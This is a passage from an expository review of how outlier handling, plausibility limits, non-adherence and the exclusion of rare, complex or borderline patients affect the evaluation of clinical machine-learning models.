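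If a hospital supplies no units, developers can often infer them from the full set of results. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD*, which describes an international dataset on kidney disease, chose the unit that best matched the distribution of values. This method suits a hospital that reports all results for a test in one unit, but it would miss a single result recorded in a different unit.

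Automatic corrections can also erase true extremes. *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne* treated a fasting glucose of 45 as 4.5 mmol/L with a missing decimal point and changed it to 81 mg/dL. This was probably right, because few women who visit a clinic for acne have a glucose of 45 mg/dL. In intensive care, 45 mg/dL can be a real and dangerous low, which the same rule would change to a normal result.

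Some unit errors produce believable numbers. *24-hour urinary total protein quantitative detection for pregnant women* reports a failed unit conversion in a pregnant patient's urine test. Laboratory staff did not question the result until a week later. The laboratory and hospital systems showed the same figure, so comparing them did not reveal the error.

### Limits of physiological possibility

Many developers flag values that a living patient could not have. reprodicu's *CLINICALLY PLAUSIBLE VALUES*, part of a pipeline for intensive care data, notes that "Plausible does not imply non-pathological", so the limits should be much wider than the normal range.

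Wang, McDermott and colleagues (2019) published an influential early set of rules in *MIMIC-Extract*. Their software turns the raw records of MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive care database, into hourly tables. Each variable has an outer and an inner pair of limits. The software sets values outside the outer pair to missing and replaces values between the two pairs with the nearest valid value. It set 5,402 measurements (0.008%) to missing and replaced 35,251 (0.05%). The limits came from the benchmark of another team, who drew them up with clinicians but did not apply them. The paper does not list the limits, but they are in a separate file that users can edit.

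These small totals hide large differences between variables. The limits corrected about 7% of readings of peak inspiratory pressure (the highest airway pressure during a ventilator breath) for being too low, but almost no heart rates. Random typing errors would not concentrate in one variable like this, so a recording habit or a badly chosen limit is the more likely cause.

Three newer sets of limits are public. The CLIF Consortium, a network of 17 institutions and 62 hospitals in North America, maintains a shared format for intensive care records and publishes its limits in *Data Validation*. The small open-source package clinops includes another set. Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026) chose their own limits for a filtering experiment in *Beyond the Model*.

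| Measurement | Subedar and colleagues | CLIF | clinops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 1 to 600 | 0 to 300 | 0 to 300 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 1 to 400 | 0 to 300 | 40 to 300 |
| Diastolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 1 to 300 | 0 to 200 | 20 to 200 |
| Breaths per minute | 1 to 70 | 0 to 60 | 0 to 80 |
| Temperature (°C) | 21 to 50 | 32 to 44 | 25 to 45 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 1 to 100 | 50 to 100 | 50 to 100 |
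| Glucose (mg/dL) | Not included | None listed | 1 to 1,500 |

Some of these ranges exclude readings that real patients can have. A body temperature of 30°C, which someone rescued from cold water might have, is inside two of the ranges but outside CLIF's. A systolic pressure of 35 mmHg, which can occur in shock, is outside the clinops range. Subedar and colleagues set their heart rate limit at 600 beats per minute to keep readings from ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and rapidly fatal rhythm in which the rate can reach 500.

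Limits for laboratory tests are harder to set. Estiri, Klann and Murphy (2019), in *A clustering approach for detecting implausible observation values*, drew up limits for 50 tests from the literature and expert judgment. Their upper limit for alanine aminotransferase, an enzyme that damaged liver cells release, was 2,500 units, but severe paracetamol poisoning can raise the level above 10,000. Their limit of 20 for troponin I, a heart protein, marked more than 39,000 results as implausible. Many of those results may have been correct, because a large heart attack can raise troponin I above 20 in the usual unit, and newer tests report in a unit 1,000 times smaller.

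*Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* accepts HbA1c results between 2.5% and 25%, limits wide enough that 99.98% of results at a Florida health system passed. These limits would reject the mistaken 75% in the eye-screening example and keep the genuine 16%. The pass rate is weak evidence of accuracy, however, because a 7% result that belongs to another patient would also pass.

A limit can also come from the measuring device. In *Data-driven curation process for describing the blood glucose management*, Robles Arévalo, Maley and colleagues (2021) prepared the glucose and insulin records in MIMIC-III for research. They removed 144 laboratory results of 1,000 mg/dL or more because the hospital's analyser could not measure accurately above that level. They also removed 146 bedside fingerstick results of 500 or more because they concluded that the hospital had recorded every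 higher reading as "500".

These removals were reasonable for a study that needed exact values, but a prediction model needs a record that the patient's glucose was dangerously high, even if the number is imprecise. *Admission blood glucose level and outcome* reports on 392 patients on a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. Of the 56 with a glucose above 400 or below 80 mg/dL, 16.1% survived, compared with 36.3% of the others. Removing those 56 would raise the cohort's survival rate from 33.4% to 36.3% and take a strong warning sign out of the data.

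### Limits based on the spread of the data

Some developers derive the limits from the data, for example by flagging every value more than three standard deviations from the mean. In the cleaned laboratory results of Robles Arévalo and colleagues, the mean glucose is 143.8 mg/dL and the standard deviation is 64.3, so the upper limit is 337 and the lower limit is below zero. This rule flags every severely high glucose but cannot flag a glucose of 12 mg/dL.

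Errors also distort the limits used to detect them. The raw MIMIC-III heart rates in the study by Subedar and colleagues include an entry of 9,999,999. With that entry, the 1,158,296 readings have a mean of 98.6 and a standard deviation of 9,291.5. A limit of three standard deviations above the mean is then about 28,000 beats per minute, so a heart rate of 5,000 would pass. After the researchers removed 507 impossible readings, the mean was 90 and the standard deviation was 24.4. The same rule would then give a limit of 163, which many real patients exceed. The 9,999,999 entry alone is large enough to account for almost all of the change. The median was 86 before and after the removal.

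Extreme values have little effect on the cutoffs of a boxplot rule because the cutoffs are based on quartiles. The rule usually flags values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) below the first quartile or above the third. A flagged value may be rare but genuine, and the rule cannot distinguish it from an error. In *Predicting Lethal Outcome (Cause) And Understanding Key Biomarkers* (2026), a study of heart attack patients, a boxplot flagged the youngest patients, including a 26-year-old. The researchers judged the ages genuine and kept them.

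Percentile rules remove a fixed share of values even if none of them are errors. Robles Arévalo and colleagues excluded single doses of regular insulin above the 99th percentile, about 18 units, after clinicians judged them to be errors. Some may have been errors, but patients with the highest glucose are also likely to need the largest doses.

Estiri and colleagues tested spread-based rules and a clustering method on about 720 million results from two Boston hospitals, using their expert limits as the reference standard. The clustering method groups similar values and flags very small groups. On average, only 0.0576% of results were implausible, so even a small false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. For a test with 10 million results, lowering specificity by 0.001 wrongly flags about 10,000 more values.

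The clustering method produced far fewer false alarms than the spread-based rules, but it was most sensitive at its loosest setting, where specificity fell as low as 0.9938 for one test. If a test had 10 million results and the average error rate, about 5,800 values would be implausible, and at that specificity the method would wrongly flag about 62,000 others. These figures depend on expert limits that may be wrong, as the troponin results suggest.

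### Capping, setting to missing and dropping the patient

After a rule flags a value, developers must decide whether to keep, cap or remove it. CLIF recommends marking outliers in an extra column and leaving the values in place. It also offers capping and advises caution about removing values. *A Multidatabase ExTRaction PipEline (METRE) for Facile Cross Validation* (2023), a pipeline for two intensive care databases, removes outliers by default but lets users switch this off.

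Capping suits true extremes, because a patient whose glucose is capped from 1,200 to 1,000 still has one of the highest values in the cohort. Capping is harmful for errors, because the placeholder 999,999 also becomes 1,000 and a patient with no result then looks critically ill. MIMIC-Extract uses two pairs of limits as a compromise, capping doubtful values and discarding absurd ones.

Setting an extreme value to missing is appropriate when the value is an error. If the value is real, the model loses a warning sign, and the usual methods for missing data may fill the gap with a typical value. Subedar and colleagues replaced any remaining gaps with zero, so if the only heart rate recorded in an hour was an error, the model received a heart rate of zero.

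Dropping the patient is the most drastic choice. If the value is an error, the cohort loses a patient whose other data may be fine, and if it is real, the cohort loses one of its sickest patients. A rule that drops patients with impossible ages would also exclude everyone over 89 in MIMIC-III, which gives their age as 300 to protect their privacy. Wang and colleagues left the 300 in place, while Robles Arévalo and colleagues replaced it with 91.4, the median age of that group.

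It also matters whether errors are removed before or after averaging. When Subedar and colleagues averaged each patient's heart rate over 24 hours before removing errors, the highest average was 555,652, which is what one reading of 9,999,999 and 17 readings of about 102 would give. Removing the false reading first would have kept the other 17 readings.

### Checks against other readings and related tests

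A second measurement is often the best evidence of whether an extreme value is an error. Robles Arévalo and colleagues paired 11,904 fingerstick glucose readings with the nearest laboratory result. When the two were less than 30 minutes apart, the median difference was 2 mg/dL, and half of the differences lay between −17 and +21. A reading of 12 beside a 216 from the other method is therefore almost certainly a unit error, since 12 mmol/L is about 216 mg/dL.

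Related tests can catch wrong results that have the right unit and a possible value. If a nurse draws blood from an arm that is receiving a glucose drip, the glucose result may be 1,200 mg/dL although the patient's glucose is normal. The drip fluid also dilutes the sample, so the haemoglobin result will be too low. If the patient's glucose really is that high, the next sample from the other arm will also be very high.

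Treatment records can also help identify recording errors. Robles Arévalo and colleagues did not match insulin doses with glucose readings below 90 mg/dL, reasoning that no clinician would give insulin at that level. Without their matching rules, some doses were paired with readings as low as 2. By the same reasoning, a glucose reading of 12 followed by insulin is probably in mmol/L rather than mg/dL. But the rule would also hide cases in which staff mistakenly gave insulin to a patient with low glucose.

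*An Innovative Concept for a Multivariate Plausibility Assessment of Simultaneously Recorded Data* presents a statistical model that sorts observations into normal, implausible and physiologically extreme. On 11 measurements from dairy cows, the model classed probable udder infections as extreme and found faulty stomach sensors. The test does not show how well the method would work in hospital patients, whose treatment changes their measurements from hour to hour.

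The next glucose reading can clean a historical record, but it does not exist yet at the index time.

### Experiments on outlier filters

Few experiments measure how outlier handling changes a model's results. Subedar and colleagues say they know of no earlier work that isolates individual filters and measures how each affects the difficulty of the task. They used a random forest to predict death in hospital and intensive care stays of more than three days, based on seven vital signs from the first 24 hours of about 46,000 admissions in MIMIC-III. They applied each filter separately and compared the results with those on unfiltered data.

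Removing impossible values changed little in the data except the extremes, and it slightly lowered performance for predicting long stays. Subedar and colleagues still recommend removing them, because a model should not rely on them. A random forest is a weak test of how much such errors matter, because it splits patients at thresholds, such as a heart rate above 110, so 9,999,999 has the same effect as 300. Logistic regression multiplies each value by a weight, so one huge entry can dominate the prediction.

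Three other filters dropped whole patients: those missing any one vital sign for ten or more consecutive hours, those with no readings at all for two or more consecutive hours, and those missing at least 10% of all hourly values. These filters changed the results more, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. It describes all three as very harmful to predicting death, but also reports that the 10% filter slightly raised accuracy and notably improved the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

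The researchers split patients into training and test groups before filtering and report scoring every version of the data on the same patients, so the better score should not come from removing hard-to-predict patients from the test set. They attribute it to a wider gap between the average vital signs of survivors and of patients who died, which made the task artificially easier. Subedar and colleagues suggest concluding that a filter has changed the problem if a statistical test finds a difference in the model's errors (p < 0.0001). With 46,000 admissions, even a trivial difference can meet that threshold, so the size of the change is more informative.

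### Training data and test data

Developers can clean training data and test data differently. Training data only have to produce a good model, so developers may drop noisy records if that helps, and an unfiltered test set will show whether it did. Test data have to show how the model will perform in use, so they must include the kinds of records it will receive.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 intensive care patients, of whom 100 die. Fifty patients have a flagged value, and 20 of them die. The model identifies 8 of those 20 deaths and 72 of the other 80, so its sensitivity is 80% when all patients are included and 90% when the flagged patients are excluded.

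The correct figure depends on the product. If the hospital's software has no filter, the model will score all 1,000 patients and its sensitivity will be 80%. If the software applies the same filter and sends flagged patients to a doctor instead of scoring them, 90% is correct for the patients who get a score. The developers should then also report the 95% coverage and the 20 deaths among the patients without a score.

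The same reasoning applies to manual corrections. If the hospital's data feed will keep sending glucose results in the wrong unit, those results should stay uncorrected in the test set, because the model will receive such values in use. Developers should, however, correct errors in the test set's reference standard, such as a wrongly recorded death, because they can make a correct prediction look wrong.

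Any limit calculated from the data, such as three standard deviations from the mean, should come from the training set alone and stay fixed, because a clinic checking one new patient has no distribution from which to calculate a new limit.

### Removing patients who did not take their treatment

A record can also mislead when every value in it is correct. A prescription shows what a doctor ordered, but the patient may never have taken the drug. Liang, Suresh and Chen (2025), in *Revealing Treatment Non-Adherence Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Using Large Language Models*, studied this in 3,623 patients with high blood pressure at the University of California, San Francisco. They paired a visit at which a doctor prescribed a drug with the notes from the next visit, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether the patient had taken the drug as prescribed.

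The language model identified 786 patients (21.7%) who had not taken their treatment as prescribed. Most had missed it, and others had taken a different dose. Physicians checked 50 pairs of visits that the model had labelled non-adherent and 50 that it had labelled adherent, and disagreed with four labels in each group. Liang and colleagues therefore report 92% precision and 92% recall.

The recall figure depends on the equal split. Adherent patients are far more common in the full cohort, so an 8% error rate among them means many more missed cases. If the same error rates held for all 3,623 patients, the model would have found about 723 of the 950 non-adherent patients, or 76%. Non-adherence that patients never mentioned to their doctor would also be absent from the notes.

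Liang and colleagues then trained models to predict whether blood pressure would be normal at the second visit. In the first experiment, they kept the training set at 300 records and raised the share of non-adherent patients from 0% to 90%. AUROC fell by 3% for logistic regression and 5% for a random forest. For the random forest, the gap in false positive rate between Black and other patients doubled from 0.125 to 0.25.

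In the second experiment, a quarter of the 1,200 training records were non-adherent. The researchers trained one random forest on all the records and another on only the 900 adherent ones. Averaged over 100 runs, AUROC was 0.695 with all the records and 0.71 with only the adherent ones, a small gain despite the smaller training set. The differences between racial groups were also smaller when the model was trained on only the adherent records.

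The test set in every experiment consisted of 500 adherent records, because Liang and colleagues wanted to know how the model performs when patients follow their treatment. That is a sensible question for a doctor choosing between drugs, but it differs from predicting a patient's blood pressure at the next visit, because nobody knows at the first visit who will take the drug. About one patient in five would fall outside the group on which the 0.71 was measured.

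Training only on adherent patients may also help because the test patients were all adherent. Excluding non-adherent patients removes 27% of Black patients and 20% of white patients. Testing both models on a set with the usual share of non-adherent patients would show whether removing them from training improves predictions in the clinic.

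## Rare, complex and borderline patients

Some patients have accurate and complete records but are unusual. They may have a rare disease, several illnesses at once, a pacemaker, an earlier operation or a pregnancy, or they may be children in a hospital that mostly treats adults. Each group is small, so developers often leave it out, but the losses add up. If ten conditions each affect 3% of patients independently, excluding all ten removes 26% of the cohort. Researchers call these many small groups the long tail. *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 4,500 distinct radiological findings, 100 times the number labelled in its own large chest X-ray dataset.

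Excluding complex patients does the most damage when complexity affects the outcome. Blum, Glynatsis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Length of Stay for General Surgery Patients*, reviewed nine studies of models that predict how long surgical patients stay in hospital. Bed managers mostly need warning about the less healthy patients, but two of the studies excluded patients whom the researchers considered "more complex" or "higher risk". Blum and colleagues rated both studies at high risk of bias from patient selection, because the stays of healthier patients are probably easier to predict.

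Another of the nine studies predicted whether a patient would go home within 12 or 24 hours, but excluded everyone who returned to hospital within 30 days. Those are probably the patients whose discharge was hardest to judge, and nobody can identify them on the day they leave. Blum and colleagues rated this a moderate risk.

The review does not measure how much these exclusions changed accuracy. One of the two studies that excluded complex patients reported an AUROC of 0.99, against 0.71 to 0.83 in studies with a low overall risk of bias. But that study had only 83 patients, and its inputs included how far patients could walk three days after surgery. Either could explain the 0.99 even if the exclusions had no effect.

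### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose the eye-screening model makes no errors on 30 patients with a rare condition. If its true error rate were 10%, the chance of 30 correct answers would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The result therefore rules out an error rate of 10% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not one of 9%.

If a model makes no errors on n cases, the upper limit p for its error rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Drug companies use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as one age group.

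| Cases with no errors | Error rate could still be | Patients needed if 1 in 100 has the condition | If 1 in 1,000 | If 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

A sample of 30,000 patients will contain an average of 30 cases of a 1-in-1,000 condition, but nearly half of such samples will contain fewer. Developers who want to be 95% sure of at least 30 cases need about 40,000 patients.

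Perfect scores on a few patients are common in published work. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial tool for adults on 958 children. It found both cases of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and all six cases of a widened space between the lungs, but these results are compatible with a true sensitivity of 22% for pneumothorax and 61% for widening. Agarwal and colleagues sensibly give the raw counts for individual findings. *Maternal Vulnerability Indicators Derived from Free-Text Clinical Documentation in Adolescent Pregnancy*, which describes a system that searches the notes of pregnant adolescents for risk factors, warns that perfect scores for infection and obesity are not precise evidence because the validation sample had few cases of either.

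Rarity also makes correct alerts scarce. *Clinical study applying machine learning to detect a rare disease* searched hospital records for undiagnosed acute hepatic porphyria, a group of inherited disorders that can cause attacks of severe abdominal pain. The model's average precision, which estimates the area under the precision-recall curve, was 6%. That is 400 times the 0.015% expected from a random ranking, but most of the patients the model ranked highly would still not have the disease. The researchers had too few known cases for the usual split into training and test sets, so they reviewed the model's predictions by hand.

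### Options for a rare group

Developers have five main options, shown here for people with albinism, whose pale retinas the eye-screening model has rarely or never seen.

| Option | In the eye-screening example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the group and say so | The instructions tell clinics not to use the model for people with albinism | Clinics must recognise these patients and examine them another way |
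| Include the group and report it separately | The report gives sensitivity for albinism with its margin of error | The margin may be too wide to be useful |
| Pool it under "other" | One result covers all rare retinal conditions | The average can hide a condition on which the model fails |
| Collect more cases | Several eye hospitals supply photographs | Time and money, and the extra cases may differ from those in clinics |
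| Train the model to pass these patients on | The model answers "see a specialist" | Staff have more patients to examine, and the model may not recognise all of them |

*Development and validation of multivariable machine learning algorithms to predict risk* describes models that help to rule out cancer in patients whom family doctors have referred urgently. The developers wanted at least 500 patients for each type of referral, so that if a model cleared 20% of them, the 100 cleared patients would be enough to estimate the share who were truly free of cancer to within about five percentage points. They built no models for sarcoma, acute leukaemia, or brain, testicular and children's cancers because the samples were too small. Clinics can apply this exclusion because the referral names the suspected cancer, although a patient referred for one cancer may turn out to have another.

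Clinics may use the model on the excluded patients anyway. Children make up 3% or less of four large public chest X-ray datasets, according to *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that applied adult imaging models to children without retraining them, and all but two reported worse results. Sensitivity for lung nodules was 68% to 100% in adults and 26% to 68% in children, and children aged two or under had the worst results across all tasks. Many of the studies used small, selective samples from one hospital, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop in performance is consistent.

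Reporting a group's results separately can show that a model performs worse for that group than the overall result suggests. Agarwal and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.94 for all 958 children, aged 2 to 14. For children under seven, the AUROC was 0.91 and specificity was 74%, compared with 0.96 and 90% for those seven and older.

Reporting a group's results separately can also show that it needs its own threshold. The manufacturer's threshold for adults was 15 on a scale of 0 to 100, but 44.5 worked best for the children. The higher threshold would remove about 76 of 134 false alarms and miss 15 more of the 200 children with a relevant finding. It would probably do slightly worse on new children, since Agarwal and colleagues chose it using the same ones. They also left out children under two, the group with the worst results in the review by Laborie and colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues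 cite an earlier test of the same tool in which accuracy rose to as much as 96.9% after the researchers excluded children under two and enlarged hearts.

Catch-all categories change meaning when developers add new labels. A chest X-ray dataset used "No Finding" for images with none of 14 listed abnormalities. When researchers extended the list to 26, an image labelled "No Finding" could contain one of the 12 new ones. Lin and colleagues replaced the label with "Normal", meaning that the radiologist's report mentioned no disease or abnormality of the heart or lungs.

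A model with no catch-all category can only label an unfamiliar finding as one of the findings it already covers. The tool that Agarwal and colleagues tested marked the correct area in a 10-year-old with a history of bone cancer in a rib, but labelled it as consolidation (fluid or infection in the lung), scarring and a nodule. In a 4-year-old with a malformation of the blood and lymph vessels in the chest wall, its output was fluid and consolidation. "Abnormal, type unknown" would have been a better label in both cases.

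Adding rare cases to a test set improves the estimate of sensitivity but distorts positive predictive value. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* evaluated a tool that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The manufacturer reported a positive predictive value of 94.1% on data in which about half the scans showed a bleed. In a trauma emergency department, where 12% of scans showed a bleed, the value was 56.7%. The difference in prevalence alone would lower 94.1% to about 69%. The rest of the drop could be due to harder cases or to chance, since the study had only 52 bleeds.

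### Long-tailed chest X-ray challenges

Research competitions offer the best evidence on training methods for rare findings. Lin and colleagues ran one in 2024 with 377,110 chest X-rays. They scored teams by mean average precision (mAP), which gives rare and common findings equal weight. The top four teams scored about 0.57 on findings present in more than 10% of images, 0.25 to 0.26 on those in 1% to 10%, and 0.13 to 0.14 on those in less than 1%.

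Average precision falls with rarity even if a model separates the cases equally well, just as it does for a random ranking. This fourfold gap therefore does not mean that the models were four times worse at recognising rare findings. But the low scores do reflect the many false alarms a clinic would get for each rare finding.

One team used a generative model to make 100 artificial X-rays for each rare finding and scored 0.136 on the rarest group. Two other teams gave rare findings more weight in training and scored 0.133 and 0.136. Lin and colleagues conclude that both methods can help. But the teams' models differed in many other ways, and the comparison doesn't include the same models without these methods, so it cannot show how much either method contributed.

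In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on the next competition, in which radiologists had checked the labels of all the test images. The main task covered 30 findings.

| Findings, by how common they are | Winning team | Second team | Sixth team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.873 | 0.870 | 0.780 |
| Common (over 10%) | 0.734 | 0.736 | 0.568 |
| Medium (1% to 10%) | 0.484 | 0.489 | 0.281 |
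| Rare (0.1% to 1%) | 0.468 | 0.455 | 0.157 |
| Very rare (under 0.1%) | 0.826 | 0.328 | 0.038 |
| All 30 | 0.585 | 0.483 | 0.236 |

The top two teams were almost equal except on the six very rare findings, which account for 0.100 of the winner's 0.102 lead. The test set had only 1,400 images, so a finding present in 0.1% of them would appear once or twice. For hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around the lung), the winner had an average precision of 1.000, the second team 0.013 and another team 0.167. If only one test image shows the finding, average precision is 1 divided by that image's rank, so the three models would have ranked it first, about 77th and sixth. One patient may therefore have contributed a third of the winner's lead.

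A second task tested six findings for which the teams had no labelled training examples. The best mAP was 0.432, but this average is also hard to interpret because some findings were much more common than others. Scoliosis, a curved spine, was present in 273 of the 384 test images, so a random ranking would have scored about 0.71 on it. The winning model scored 0.878. Infarction (dead lung tissue) was present in three images, and the model scored 0.023 on it.

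These results suggest that models cannot yet reliably name rare findings that they have not learned. Referring such patients to a clinician may be easier, because the model only has to detect that something is unusual. However, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), general methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs catch stark outliers but struggle with subtle differences in how an image was taken.

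### Hidden subgroups

Developers can report a group separately only if they know it exists. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. Doctors insert a chest drain to treat a pneumothorax, so the 80% of positive cases that had one were already being treated, and the model did worse on the untreated patients, who needed it most.

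The same paper describes a hip fracture model with 98.1% sensitivity on 643 fractures. On the 81 of these that were through the neck of the thigh bone, sensitivity was 91.1%. They were 13% of the fractures but about 7 of the 12 the model missed.

On a set of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", a model's AUROC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware, compared with 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Plates and screws are easy to see, so a test set with many of them can make the model look better at finding disease than it is.

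Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare several ways to find such groups. A radiologist can label likely subgroups in the test set beforehand, but will miss any that nobody thought of. Someone can review the model's errors for patterns, but may overlook a rare group. An algorithm can sort images into clusters for people to inspect. In the pneumothorax data, 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors had a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few. On the limb X-rays, clustering did not separate the groups usefully.

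Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied a newer clustering method to a model that detects enlarged hearts, using 223,228 chest X-rays. The model's sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded characteristics such as age, sex, race and type of X-ray, and from 10% to 98% across 15 groups that the clustering method found.

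Part of this wider range comes from the method itself, because the algorithm used the model's own predictions to form the groups. A group of images that the model mostly classifies as positive will have high sensitivity and low specificity. In the group with 98% sensitivity, for example, specificity was 2%. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, varied less, from 0.67 to 0.89.

The clusters can still be useful leads. Pacemakers were a defining feature of one of the worst groups, although only 200 test images had pacemaker labels. Two groups, both with many tubes and other devices, had sensitivities of 39% and 15%, and the recorded data did not explain the difference.

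Deep networks learn to ignore differences that are irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as small changes in exposure. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* points out that clusters based on a network's internal features may therefore also miss failures that those differences cause.

Once developers have found hidden groups, they can train the model to do better on the groups where it performs worst. Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, sorted 9,948 skin images into seven clusters by appearance. AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 in six clusters, and the seventh had no cancers. They compared training that balances performance across such clusters with training that balances it across demographic groups. With their best method, averaged over three types of image, AUROC in the worst-performing demographic group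 rose from 0.851 to 0.869, and overall AUROC rose from 0.901 to 0.905.

These are modest gains, and one of the other methods did slightly worse on the worst group. Masroor and colleagues also prove that no demographic group can have a higher error than the worst cluster, provided each group consists of whole clusters. In their skin data every cluster contains both men and women, so the guarantee doesn't cover either sex.

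### Borderline cases

A borderline patient may have a common disease at a stage where experts cannot agree whether it is present. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial software on 6,904 retinal photographs from a Korean hospital. Three specialists labelled each photograph for three diseases, and a senior ophthalmologist reviewed the remaining disagreements. When the senior ophthalmologist could not decide either, the researchers excluded the photograph, because calculating accuracy required a yes-or-no label. They excluded 131 photographs because of uncertainty about age-related macular degeneration (damage to the centre of the retina), 47 because of uncertainty about diabetic retinopathy and 23 because of uncertainty about a blocked retinal vein. They also left 95 photographs with a wasting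 form of macular damage out of the first analysis, and they state that the results do not apply to that form.

Removing borderline cases usually raises AUROC. Suppose the eye-screening model scores ten photographs, and a more detailed scan later settles every diagnosis.

| | Graders were sure | Graders were unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.55, 0.35 |
| Healthy | 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.45 |

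The ten photographs form 25 pairs of one diseased and one healthy photograph. The model ranks 22 of them correctly, so the AUROC is 0.88. All three mistakes are in pairs where the graders were unsure of both photographs. Without the four uncertain photographs, nine pairs remain. The model ranks all nine correctly, so the AUROC is 1.00.

Developers can calculate how much such an exclusion could change sensitivity and specificity. The table below shows this calculation for the software that Baek and colleagues tested, using their counts of missed cases and false alarms. Sensitivity would be lowest if every excluded photograph showed disease that the software missed, and specificity would be lowest if every one showed no disease but the software flagged it. Kappa measures agreement between the three specialists, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

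| Disease | Kappa | Photographs excluded as undecidable | Sensitivity: reported, worst case | Specificity: reported, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | 0.66 | 131 | 92.9%, 81.7% | 93.8%, 91.7% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.90 | 47 | 93.1%, 85.6% | 98.9%, 98.1% |
| Blocked retinal vein | 0.97 | 23 | 99.4%, 92.9% | 92.5%, 92.2% |

In the best case, each figure would rise by less than one percentage point. Baek and colleagues warn that specificity may be "marginally optimistic", but the exclusions could affect sensitivity more, because far fewer photographs show disease than show healthy eyes. The worst case is unlikely, since the manufacturer set the software to flag cases readily. The calculation needs no new data, and developers could publish it whenever they exclude undecidable cases.

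Developers can also keep the undecidable photographs as a third category and report how often the model calls them positive or negative. For macular degeneration, these would be only 1.9% of the total. The product itself could answer "uncertain" and send the patient to a specialist, but this would mean more examinations.

Graded labels keep more information than yes-or-no labels. If two of three specialists see disease, the label can be 0.67 instead of "yes", and the developers can check whether the model's score rises with the share of specialists who see disease. But the labels also reflect the specialists' habits. In the Korean study, one specialist called 17.4% of photographs positive for macular degeneration and another called 7.8% positive.

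When reviewers disagree about a case, developers can also ask another expert. In the 2026 chest X-ray challenge, two radiologists reviewed 159 candidate images for one of the two test sets. They agreed that 30 were positive and disagreed on 53. A more experienced colleague confirmed 49 of those 53, so keeping only the images they agreed on would have cut the final set from 79 to 30. Even so, Dong and colleagues suspect that their selection favoured textbook examples, which may be one reason every team scored higher on this set than on the other.

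Referring disagreements to another person does not always correct errors. Baek and colleagues simulated a workflow in which the software and one specialist each read every photograph, and a second specialist settled any disagreement. For macular degeneration, this corrected 64% to 94% of the software's false alarms but only 3% to 30% of its missed cases, depending on the specialists. The specialists often missed the same borderline disease as the software.

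### The case for a narrow cohort

A narrow cohort gives the model a clearer signal. If "abnormal" covers diabetic damage, blocked veins and inherited diseases, the model has to learn several different patterns under one label, with few examples of some. A group whose anatomy differs may also need a separate threshold, as the children's X-rays did.

Narrow claims are also safer. Three pregnant women in a test set of 2,200 patients hardly change the accuracy figures and are too few to show how well the model works in pregnancy. But a clinic may read "tested on all adults with diabetes" as permission to use the model on pregnant patients. Diabetic eye damage can progress quickly during pregnancy, so a missed case could be unusually harmful. If the developers exclude pregnant patients and say so, the clinic knows to send them to a specialist.

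A narrow product can also help many people sooner. Developers were able to build models for the common cancer referrals without waiting for enough sarcoma cases, and they can add patient groups later as data accumulate.

The main weakness of this argument is that developers may never add the excluded groups. Agarwal and colleagues partly attribute the small number of products for children to a smaller market and to shortages of children's X-rays and of specialists to label them. Most rare groups face the same obstacles, so a temporary exclusion can easily become permanent.

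### The case for a broad cohort

Clinics cannot exclude patients for a rare disease that nobody has diagnosed yet, so patients with such a disease will reach the model even if its developers excluded that disease.

Predictions are also often most valuable for complex patients. Most doctors can guess when a healthy patient will go home after a routine operation. They may need more help with a patient who has heart failure and kidney disease and lives alone, but if a model's cohort had no such patients, there is little evidence that it can help.

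Including rare conditions doesn't necessarily make a model worse on common ones. In the 2023 chest X-ray challenge, the top four teams had an mAP of 0.35 to 0.37 on 26 findings. In 2024, the main task had 40 findings and the top scores fell to about 0.28, but the 2024 teams still scored 0.37 on the original 26. The teams and test images had changed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows how an overall score can fall because the task became broader. Developers who compete on that score have an incentive to leave out rare findings.

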